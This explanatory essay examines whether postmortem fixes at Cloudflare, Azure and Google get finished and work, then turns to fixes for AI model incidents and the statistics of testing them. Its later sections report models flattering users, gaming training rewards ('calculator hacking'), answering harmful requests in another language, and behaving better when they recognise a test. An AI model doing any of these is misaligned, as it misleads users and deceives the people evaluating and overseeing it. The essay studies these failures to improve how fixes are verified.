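A second power failure provided a much better test of Cloudflare's first Code Orange. On 2 November 2023, a data centre near Portland, Oregon, lost power, and many of the services that customers use to manage their Cloudflare settings were down for at least six hours. In the Code Orange that followed, Cloudflare moved engineers from other work to prepare for another such failure. The same data centre lost power again on 26 March 2024. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that customers could log in and change their settings seven minutes after the power failed. Restarting the data centre took about 10 hours, compared with 72 the first time.

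Some of Cloudflare's fixes were still unfinished when the power failed a second time. Its analytics service, which shows customers their traffic, still depended on the failed data centre and did not fully recover until later that day. Cloudflare had explained in its first postmortem that, before 2023, it deliberately left its logging systems out of its backup arrangements because it considered delayed analytics acceptable. By March 2024 it had added backups for sending logs to customers, and these worked.

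Cloudflare is the source for these times too, but its customers would have noticed another six hours without access to their settings. The incident is therefore stronger evidence than an announcement that the work is complete. But it doesn't show how much Code Orange achieved in five months, because the database changes behind the quick recovery took more than a year.

### Azure's labels

Microsoft's reviews of incidents at Azure, its cloud business, end with a list of promised fixes, each marked "Completed" or given an estimated month of completion.

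Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), for example, includes a review of an incident on 30 September 2026, when a surge of updates overwhelmed a system that manages network gateways. Microsoft had completed one of the review's five action items, and expected to finish another in October 2026, two in March 2027 and the last in June 2027, about nine months after the incident. Another review covers a failure in Sweden the day before, which disrupted Azure OpenAI, a service through which customers use OpenAI's models. Microsoft had completed three of that review's seven items, with three more due in October and one in December.

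The table adds two earlier reviews, one from January 2024 and one from April 2026.

| Incident | Items | Marked "Completed" | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource management failure, January 2024 | 11 | 4 | March 2024 |
| Failure to create or change resources in the eastern US, April 2026 | 6 | 1 | September 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI, 29 September 2026 | 7 | 3 | December 2026 |
| Network gateways, 30 September 2026 | 5 | 1 | June 2027 |

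Together the four reviews list 29 items, of which 9 (31%) are labelled "Completed". Microsoft generally finishes its internal retrospective within 14 days and then publishes the final review, so the labels probably describe the first few weeks and 31% is not Microsoft's overall completion rate. Engineers carried out some items during the incidents, including the rollback that ended the gateway incident and the health check change that restored Azure OpenAI. Without these two, the September counts fall to none of four for the gateway incident and two of six for Azure OpenAI.

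Microsoft doesn't seem to update the labels after the estimated dates pass. Four items in the September reviews had an estimate of October 2026, and a copy of the page stored on 25 November still showed all four as estimates. An older copy, Microsoft (2024), shows estimates of February or March for seven items from the January 2024 review, although it already includes an incident from 19 April. Microsoft could have missed all of these dates, but it is more likely that it did the work and didn't update the labels.

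The labels therefore show what Microsoft planned, so its completion rate can only be estimated as a range. By 25 November, Microsoft had completed at least 4 of the 12 items from the two September reviews, or 8 if it also finished the four planned for October. That puts the rate between 33% and 67%, assuming it finished none of the later items early.

Better labels wouldn't help with every item. After breaks in undersea cables disrupted services in South Africa in March 2024, Microsoft said in its review that it was "evaluating" another network path, to the United Arab Emirates, by June. It could complete that item by deciding not to add the path. Other items take a long time. In the same review, Microsoft scheduled its own capacity on a new cable along Africa's east coast for December 2025, 21 months after the incident.

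Some items have no completion date. In a June copy of Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a preliminary review of a cooling failure lists work to help the slowest services recover faster, with an estimated completion of "TBD".

### The repairs to Azure Front Door

Microsoft did report again after two outages in October 2025 affected Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and apps from more than 200 locations around the world. It published a table of repairs in December (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*) and published it again in March with new statuses (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Azure Front Door*).

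| Repair | 19 December 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the release of customers' settings safer (four repairs) | Completed | Completed |
| Keep traffic flowing if a server fails to process new settings | Completed | Completed |
| Try out new settings in a separate process on each server | January 2026 | Completed |
| Provide a backup for critical Microsoft services hit on 29 October | Completed | Completed |
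| Automate the backup and add more services | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Recover from a crash in about an hour | Completed | Completed |
| Recover from a crash in under 10 minutes | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Separate customers so that one can't disrupt another | June 2026 | June 2026 |

In three months, Microsoft completed one more of the eight entries, bringing the total to five, and one deadline slipped by a month. Readers can see the delay only by comparing the two tables, because the March version gives only the new date.

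In the March post, Microsoft also defines "Completed" as broadly deployed in production. In January 2026 it tested one of the repairs by feeding deliberately faulty settings to the separate process. The process crashed, as intended, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds, with no effect on customers' traffic.

The count depends on how Microsoft groups the work. The first row covers four repairs, and counting them separately would raise the March figure from 5 of 8 (63%) to 8 of 11 (73%). The December post also promised two kinds of extra testing by February, but neither had its own row. In March, Microsoft reported only that its work on releasing settings was complete.

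The repairs slowed the rollout of customers' settings changes, which the table does not show. Before the outages, a change took about 5 to 10 minutes to reach the whole network. With the new safeguards it took about 45 minutes, which Microsoft had reduced to about 20 by March.

### Who publishes follow-ups

Companies choose whether to report on the fixes they promised, and those that have finished them have more reason to do so. According to Surfing Complexity, Cloudflare publishes the most detailed incident reports in the industry, so its record is a poor guide to companies that publish a short apology and never follow up.

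The outages with follow-ups are also unusual. Cloudflare had declared only one Code Orange before the 2025 outages, and the second Front Door outage affected every application on the service. Fixes are probably more likely to get done than ordinary action items when senior managers pay attention to them and teams drop other work for them. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2025) has covered only broad incidents since June 2022, so smaller ones may not appear there. Cloudflare reported in May that it had made its backlog of tickets for preventing incidents more visible within the company, but it didn't publish a count.

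However, the worst outages can also require the hardest fixes. Changing how a global network receives its settings takes much longer than adding an alert, so a company could be slower to keep its most public promises than the rest. Publishing a promise may also make a company more likely to keep it, because customers can ask about it. Cloudflare's record doesn't show whether it finished its fixes because it had announced them or because it is a diligent company that would have finished them anyway.

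A fairer study would start from the promises instead of the follow-ups. A researcher could list every fix promised in public postmortems during one year and ask each company which ones it had completed. Suppose the list had 100 fixes, and companies reported on 30, of which they had completed 25. Counting only those 30 would give a completion rate of 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 70 were completed.

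## Does finishing the action items prevent the next incident?

Google's engineers take it almost for granted that finishing action items prevents outages. Lunney and colleagues argue that leaving an item open means accepting the same outage again, and Google's workbook warns that teams often forget items they don't formally track, "resulting in outages". Neither source gives figures, but the workbook describes one set of fixes that seems to have worked.

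### The erased disks

Google keeps some servers in other companies' buildings to speed up users' connections. When it retires a rack of these servers, software erases every disk in the rack. Once, the erasure worked but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again to find out why. This time the software requested a list of the rack's active machines, which came back empty because it had already retired them all. A bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter" rather than "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every server of this kind worldwide.

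Users' connections went instead to Google's main data centres, which had enough spare capacity that few people noticed the slight delay. Reinstalling the machines took two days. Google then spent several weeks checking its automation and adding safeguards, so that running the process twice would do no harm.

Three years later, a similar incident took some of these servers out of service and slowed connections again. According to Google, the earlier action items "dramatically reduced" how far and how fast the failure spread. The fixes limited the harm without preventing the repeat, so a count of repeat incidents would not show this benefit. But Google gives no measurements, and it chose the case to teach engineers the value of postmortems.

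A fix can also work in one system while the same defect remains in others. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures*, describe how a global finance company used AI to look for the causes of its incidents. After finding a defect behind one slow system, they scanned 5,535 software projects and found the same defect in 415 files. The slow system improved after engineers fixed it, but an action item to repair only that system would have been complete while hundreds of copies of the defect remained in use.

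Jin and colleagues, some of whom work at the bank HSBC, also report 45% fewer major incidents over a year. They had no comparison group, and the share of changes that failed fell by about as much, so safer releases could explain the improvement just as well as better repairs.

### Learning instead of fixing

In the abstract of the conference talk *A Tale of Two Postmortems*, Microsoft engineer Lund (2019) describes companies frustrated that the repairs from their reviews don't help prevent repeat incidents.

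Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a doctor's short treatise on accidents in hospitals and other complex systems, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Such systems always contain many small flaws, and a serious accident happens only when several combine. The flaws keep changing as people change the system, so the same combination is very unlikely to recur even if nobody fixes anything. Remedies aimed at the last accident also add parts and connections, which bring new flaws and make trouble harder to spot. On this view, a company could complete every action item and be no safer.

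John Allspaw, whose essay helped to spread blameless postmortems, makes a milder criticism in *Findings From The Field* (2020). He calls action items "amazing things to do" but insists that learning is not the same as fixing. Engineers like to fix things, and they propose a remedy as soon as they have a plausible guess about the cause. If the guess is shallow, the item may be far too large or miss the problem. Allspaw would use the review meeting to understand the incident and write the action items later, even if only a day later.

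J. Paul Reed studied what else engineers do with postmortems. In *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, Reed reports that 91% of survey respondents considered recording remediation items, another name for action items, to be the core purpose of the review. The article doesn't give the number of respondents. It also describes a company where the list mattered much less. For three months, Reed observed twelve engineers there, from the development, operations and security teams, and found that they used postmortems in different ways:

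- Operations engineers looked for trends across incidents and built up a store of reference notes.
- Developers looked for causes, wrote requirements for new work and explained old decisions to colleagues.
- Security engineers relied on postmortems more than the others did to decide what to work on.

One of the company's outages began when a team released a new version of its service, days after a security engineer had disabled some options in a networking library used across the company. The review found that the security team had no record of which versions of the library were in use, so it began tracking them and asking teams with old versions what was stopping them from upgrading. A hurried list of fixes might have addressed only the disabled options.

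Teams at this company worked out their own fixes before the review, set their own priorities and could decline a fix. A team with more important work might accept a series of small outages that it could repair quickly. If those outages hurt other teams or customers, the teams discussed their circumstances and priorities again instead of handing over a list of tasks.

The study is evidence that such an arrangement can exist, but not that it prevents more incidents. Reed (2018) calls the findings "existence proofs" in *Maps, Context, and Tribal Knowledge*, the master's thesis behind the article. Reed chose a company that already performed well, so its engineers might have done equally well with a strict list and deadlines. The library story also ends with the security team changing its practices, which many companies would have recorded as two action items.

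Reed's argument from aviation has the same difficulty. Crew resource management, which improved how flight crews communicate and work together, came from comparing many accidents rather than from the repairs after any one of them. That is a good reason to study incidents together, but airlines still had to train their crews before the insight could improve safety.

### When the fix causes the failure

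Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that a completed fix can also cause an incident. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), he proposes that most major incidents in an already reliable system will involve either an attempt to deal with a smaller problem or a safeguard that behaves unexpectedly. One of his examples is a 2015 outage of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in which healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. They were following a procedure that Hochstein presumes was meant to protect against faults.

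Hochstein found another example in a repair at Azure, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) explains:

1. Microsoft started work on an optical device in its network to remove a risk to reliability.
2. A bug widened the job to every optical device that carried traffic out of one data centre.
3. A safety check examined the devices one at a time, so it missed the effect of isolating all of them together and approved the work.
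4. The devices lost their routes, which cut the connection between the data centre and the wider network.
5. The system that should have reversed the change automatically depended on the same connection, so it failed too.

During an outage on July 23, 2026, traffic could not properly enter or leave Azure's West US region. The network appears to have taken 3 hours and 42 minutes to recover, and the last services 4 hours and 57 minutes (Barua, 2026, *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*). Barua, whose company monitors cloud services, counted 19 services from other providers that reported problems as a result.

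The Azure work was a device repair rather than a postmortem action item, so it supports Hochstein's argument only by analogy. Cloudflare's outage of February 2026 is a closer match, because the task that deleted customers' addresses was part of the company's programme of fixes. In September 2026, an existing safeguard made an Azure OpenAI outage worse. According to Microsoft's review, servers restarted automatically whenever they could not reach their database. The restarts left fewer servers to answer requests, which overloaded the rest and caused more restarts.

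These cases don't show how often fixes do harm. A fix that causes an outage gets a postmortem, but one that prevents an outage usually leaves no trace. Suppose a company completes 200 fixes in a year, of which 1 in 100 causes an incident and 1 in 10 prevents one. The fixes cause 2 incidents and prevent 20, but a reader of the company's postmortems will see only the 2. In *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis on 348 reports, Aldea (2025) calls software changes a leading cause of failures. Software changes include new features as well as fixes, so this finding isn't specific to action items.

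Surfing Complexity's *Action item template* is a long form that engineers would fill in before making a fix. They would describe what the fix will cost, what other work it will displace, what a bug in it could do and how it might interact badly with the rest of the system. One reader commented that engineers would ignore such a form or report fewer incidents to avoid it. That seems likely for a form of this length, but it is worth keeping the question of how the company will notice if a completed fix contributes to a later incident. The argument lacks a count of harmful fixes, and the answers would supply one.

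### How often known failures return

Cook's argument depends on accidents rarely repeating themselves. In *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, Saha and Hoi (2022) studied more than 2,000 investigations of serious incidents at Salesforce, which sells business software online. They compared incidents by counting the words shared by the descriptions of symptom, cause and resolution. Near-repeats of earlier incidents kept occurring throughout the period studied. They were about as severe as new incidents and took about as long to resolve, even though engineers had written up the earlier cases.

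*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored incidents by their relevance to past ones. It found that 18.8% had a very close match (above 0.8 on the paper's scale), 10.7% had almost nothing in common with any earlier incident (below 0.2), and the other 70.5% fell in between.

Incidents with similar descriptions may not share a cause. Reports of two unrelated failures may look much alike if engineers ended both by restarting a server. Neither study covered whether companies had completed the action items from the earlier incidents, so some repeats may have followed a finished fix that didn't work.

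Similar accidents could also be common even if Cook is right that identical ones are rare. Fixing the fault behind Cloudflare's November 2025 outage could not have prevented the one in December, but releasing settings gradually might have limited both. Cook's objection is therefore strong against narrow items and much weaker against broad ones. Lunney and colleagues ask for plans that address every contributing cause and include items to mitigate future incidents as well as prevent them. For example, the ferry company's payment alert would help with almost anything that makes payments fail, while a slower stand-in processor guards against only one kind of mistake.

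Timing may matter as much as completion. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) covers a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service, where 93.8% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. If serious incidents elsewhere follow the same pattern, a fix that takes the full eight weeks Atlassian allows will arrive too late for most repeats. This favours a quick, partial fix in the first days, followed by the larger project.

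The 93.8% is a share of only the incidents that recurred, though. It excludes incidents where a slow fix prevented a repeat, so it probably makes slow fixes look less useful than they are. Many of the incidents may also have been too minor for a postmortem.

### What anyone can check

Some people who sell incident software think the emphasis on learning has gone too far. Evans (2023), a co-founder of incident.io, argues in *Learning from incidents is not the goal* that learning matters because it makes a business more successful, and that a week spent investigating a few minutes of minor trouble is hard to justify. Most of incident.io's customers have more basic problems, such as losing track of their follow-ups. Advocates of learning have commercial interests too. Allspaw's consultancy, Adaptive Capacity Labs, offers companies "Learning, Not Just Fixing" (*Company Profile*). Cook was a partner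 in the same firm, so the two are not independent sources.

A stronger reply is that other people can check a change. A colleague can make a batch of payments fail and see whether the alert goes off, but nobody can test "we learned a lot" that way. Hochstein concedes part of this in Surfing Complexity, writing that "Learning is fuzzy, actions are concrete." Allspaw proposes that companies count how many people outside the affected teams choose to read each write-up or attend the review. Those counts would at least show which reviews nobody cares about, but not whether readers did anything differently afterwards. A dramatic outage will also attract more readers than a dull one with a more useful lesson.

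Hochstein also believes that action items need no time in the meeting because teams already have strong incentives to prevent a repeat. Surfing Complexity cites as evidence the items finished before the review, but those are probably the easy ones, or the ones a single team can do alone. Google found urgent items still open after a long time, and some work has to be handed from one team to another. Both suggest that incentives are often not enough to get every item finished.

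Still, the argument is mostly about when to discuss fixes, not whether to make them. Hochstein expects teams to produce better action items if they understand the incident first, and wants them to choose the work at a later planning meeting. A company can follow that advice and still give each item an owner, a date and a test. *Howie the Post Incident Guide*, which favours more learning, quotes psychologist Gary Klein's formula that better performance comes from fewer errors plus more insight.

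### A study that could settle it

No published data appear to link the completion of action items to later incidents. To test for a link, researchers could track serious incidents at several companies for a few years and record each action item's risk, its expected difficulty, how closely managers watched it and the date the change went into use. Atlassian's database of postmortems and tickets may already contain some of this information.

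Reviewers who don't know which items were finished would then judge whether each later incident shared an important cause with an earlier one. They would also record whether a completed fix had contributed to the later incident and how much harm the incident did, so that the study could detect a benefit like the one Google describes. Great Circle points out that a company with more users, features and engineers should expect more incidents, so the researchers should account for growth by counting repeats per million transactions, say, rather than in total.

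Researchers need the date of each fix because a repeat incident can lead a team to finish an old item. If they sorted items into finished and unfinished only at the end of the year, they would wrongly count that repeat as having happened after the fix. An item should count as unfinished until the change is in use.

The hardest problem is that teams don't choose at random which items to finish. The riskiest ones may be the most difficult, which makes them less likely to get done, but managers may also watch them most closely, which makes them more likely to get done. Suppose researchers follow 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk items. Finishing an item halves the chance of a repeat, from 40% to 20% for high-risk items and from 10% to 5% for low-risk ones. A simple comparison could still give very different answers:

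| What teams finish | Repeats per 100 finished items | Repeats per 100 unfinished items | Apparent effect of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 high-risk and 20 low-risk items, because managers watch the risky ones | 17 | 16 | None |
| 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk items, because the risky ones are harder | 8 | 34 | About three-quarters fewer repeats |

Comparing high-risk items only with other high-risk items would recover the true effect in this example. Real priorities are cruder, so two items with the same priority can carry different risks, and managers may notice the more dangerous one. Their attention can also prevent a repeat before the fix is ready, if it makes engineers more careful with that part of the system. The study should therefore compare items that match in risk, difficulty and management attention, but it would still miss differences that nobody recorded.

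Choosing at random which action items to finish first would deal with those differences. No company should leave a dangerous fault in place for research, but most teams have more work than they can start at once. Among items of similar risk that would have to wait anyway, a company could randomly choose half to do first and give both halves the same attention from managers. It would then compare how often incidents repeat in each half between the day the first half is finished and the day work on the second half begins. If finishing an item cut the chance of a repeat in that period from 20% to 10%, a study with about 200 items in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

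If managers insist on setting the order, the company could randomly assign help instead, such as an extra engineer for a month. Suppose help raises the completion rate from 40% to 60%, and repeats fall from 20% to 18%. If help works only by getting items finished, then completing an item lowers the chance of a repeat by 10 percentage points (the 2-point fall in repeats divided by the 20-point rise in completion). That is the same benefit per completed item as before, but help changes whether an item gets finished for only a fifth of the items, so the study would need about 6,000 items in each half.

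Neither draw could include the most urgent items, because no responsible manager would postpone them at random. Engineers can test the fixes for these items by recreating the original failure under controlled conditions, once before the fix and once after. They would learn within days whether the fix works against that failure, but they would still have to estimate how likely the failure was to happen again.

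## When is a fix to an AI model finished?

Suppose the ferry company adds a chatbot to its website, built on another company's AI model, and the chatbot promises a refund on a non-refundable ticket. This is a model incident, meaning that the failure is the model's behaviour. The servers are healthy and the logs record a successful reply. The chatbot may have answered the same question correctly nine times out of ten before the fix, so one correct answer afterwards is very little evidence that the fix worked.

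Fixes for ordinary service faults are easier to check because a server can count its own timeouts, while someone has to read the chatbot's replies to find a false promise. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Nearly all were faults such as timeouts, crashes and failed servers. About five involved invalid output, which the study traced to wrong settings. After one repair, a customer's timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% within a month. The study doesn't report whether such gains lasted or how many follow-up tasks engineers completed.

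### Four kinds of fix

The ferry company or the model's developer can respond in four ways. The filter speeds are rough estimates because developers rarely publish them.

| Fix | Speed | Evidence that it is in place | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions given to the model | Hours | The text of the instructions | Someone removes them, or a new model follows them less closely |
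| Add a filter or monitor | Probably days or weeks | Messages that should trigger it do so | Someone makes it less sensitive, or people use the model in a product without it |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Test results for the version in use, before and after | Later training weakens the correction, or the next model never receives it |
| Change testing and release | A day to announce, but no effect until the next release | Published results of the new test, or a launch that it stopped | Staff skip or overrule the test |

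OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how quickly a developer can change a model's instructions. On a Friday in April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Late that Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A rollback like this also removes the update's improvements, and it works only if the older model didn't have the same fault.

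Outsiders can sometimes read the instructions given to a model. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on the published code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The code contains an instruction, stated twice, not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they are relevant. This proves that the fix is in place, but not that the model follows the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without it.

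A filter works outside the model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes a router the company uses to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models better suited to them. The router needs to be checked again whenever OpenAI replaces one of those models.

Filters are also hard to tune when the problem is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 that show these signs and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in distress.

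A filter can also make up for a weakness in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, in deliberately difficult conversations, 86.6% of the model's replies complied with the company's rules on sexual content, down from 92.6% for the previous model. OpenAI relies on safeguards in ChatGPT to limit the effect, but other products that use the same model may not have them.

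Retraining a model to correct one fault can cause another. *Arkios* (2026) describes a small English–Nepali model that refused harmful requests in English but answered them in Nepali. Adding Nepali safety examples to the training data closed that gap but made the model less reliable at using software tools, which a test of the original fault alone would have missed.

Changes to testing and release guard against future failures but don't help people using the current model. In October 2025, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported results for both, so outsiders could see that the tests were in use, but not how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch.

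### Better, but not perfect

A model can give different answers to the same question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeatedly gave a small model the same prompts at its least random setting, and about 5.5% of the responses were still failures. If a fault occurred at that rate, three checks in a row would miss it 84% of the time.

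A behavioural fix therefore usually lowers a failure rate without bringing it to zero. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of the improvement for mental health:

- In real conversations, the rate of unsatisfactory responses fell by an estimated 65%.
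- In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of unsatisfactory responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.
- Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses than from GPT-4o, an older model.

The clinicians' figure uses a different starting point. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across all the topics they reviewed. All three measures show an improvement, but they can't show that the fix is finished unless the company has decided what failure rate it will accept.

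Whether a fix is finished depends on how much harm each failure does and how often it could happen. Suppose a ferry company's chatbot answers 200,000 refund questions a year, and each false promise costs $40. A failure rate of 1 in 100 would cost $80,000 a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $800. The company might accept the lower rate, but a developer whose model answers people in danger might not.

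### How many clean trials are enough?

The company tests the chatbot on refund questions after a fix and finds no false promises. How much this proves depends on how many questions it asked. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and the trials are independent, the largest failure rate still consistent with a clean test follows in three steps:

1. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
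2. To have 95% confidence, the company looks for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If no failure appears in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the more exact figure of 29,956. The 95% is how often a test of this length would reveal a fault that occurs at that rate, not the probability that the fix works.

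| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 99% |
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

The second row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 700 if none of them produces a failure. Kaur also stresses that small tests are useful for common faults, since about 300 trials without a failure can rule out a rate of 1 in 100. A single failure raises the number of trials needed, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials with no other failure.

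A company that reports a failure rate of 0% should therefore publish the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that without that number or a rounding rule, 0% may not even mean zero failures. For example, a company could round 4 failures in 1,000 trials down to 0%.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for AI too, because developers often use another model to grade the answers. If the grader catches half of the false refund promises, 30,000 apparently clean trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 5,000.

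A method that uses more than a count of failures can need fewer trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, even if none had appeared, and projected the risk to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but an error of a factor of ten could put a true risk of 1 in 1,000 at 1 in 10,000.

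### When a test differs from real use

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many versions of the same question. Suppose the ferry company writes 1,200 refund questions and rewords each one until it has 25 versions. If results for versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones under Kaur's approximate correction. A test with no failures would then rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,900.

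The test questions may also differ from those customers ask. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By one measure of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. People who deliberately attack a model may write prompts more like the tests, so the gap matters most for everyday failures such as the refund promise. Staff at the ferry company might write short, clear questions, while customers ask about refunds halfway through a long complaint. Unless the two sets of questions are similar enough, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate for customers' questions, however many questions the staff write.

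Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of tests of their behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the ferry company's test questions as tests and always answers those correctly, but never mistakes a customer's question for a test. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials then measure its normal behaviour, so a clean result rules out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The company wouldn't know this, because it can't tell which questions the model recognised.

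Replaying real conversations reduces both problems. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts were correct in 7.

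The method was much less reliable for some individual rates. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, they found no evidence that their forecasts were more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same. A developer therefore still needs to measure the rate after release.

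### When a new model arrives

A corrected behaviour can return in the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and it rose again with GPT-5.4. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Training had rewarded creature metaphors under that personality, and they had spread to replies without it.

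OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data included many examples with goblins. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and added the instruction to Codex to suppress the habit in the meantime.

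If OpenAI had marked the problem as fixed in March, that would have been reasonable for GPT-5.4 but wrong for GPT-5.5. The fix was never complete and didn't carry over, because the cause was still present in the new model's training. The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but a subtler and more harmful behaviour could return without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's October 2025 fix to how its model responds to people in distress may have been partly lost in the next model. The table shows the share of responses that broke OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult conversations, calculated from the scores in the GPT-5.1 system card.

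| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 74.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 11.7% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.1 Instant kept most of the improvement, but its failure rate was about twice that of the October model for mental health and four times for emotional reliance. Early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement for mental health and a decline for emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

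A model's test scores can change even when the model doesn't. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier, implies that the August model had a failure rate of 49.3% for emotional reliance, compared with 31.2% in the later document. OpenAI had warned that these new tests might change. Developers should therefore run the old and new models through the same test at the same time instead of comparing a new score with one from an old report.

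*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared an older and a newer model from each of nine families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points. The study didn't track particular fixes, and 40 scenarios are too few to measure small changes. But the two largest increases were statistically clear, so a developer can't assume that a newer model will behave at least as well as an older one.

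The ferry company could deal with this by recording what its "done" label applies to: "No false refund promises in 30,000 replayed customer questions, using the March model and the instructions of 10 March. Reopen if either changes." If each question costs one cent to replay and grade, repeating the test would cost $300.

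## Have AI developers made the fixes they promised?

AI developers are much less exact in public than the ferry company, whose label states how many questions it replayed, on which model, and when to reopen the item. The record below covers 34 changes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok) promised or announced after model incidents, in statements from April 2025 to November 2026. None had a named owner. Only two had a date that outsiders could hold the company to, and both were promises to publish something.

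Each change gets one status:

- Shown by outside evidence: people outside the company can see the result for themselves or have reported on it.
- Reported done: the company says it has made the change, and the evidence is its own word.
- Partly done: the company has made some of the change, or was still working on it when it last reported.
- No public evidence: a full search finds no sign of the change.
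- Reversed: the company made the change and later undid it.

A full search would mean reading every later release note, news story and system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). The record lists a promise as "unresolved" when the known evidence comes from less than a full search and fits no other status. The company may well have kept such a promise.

### OpenAI's flattering update

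OpenAI launched the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably favoured agreeable answers.

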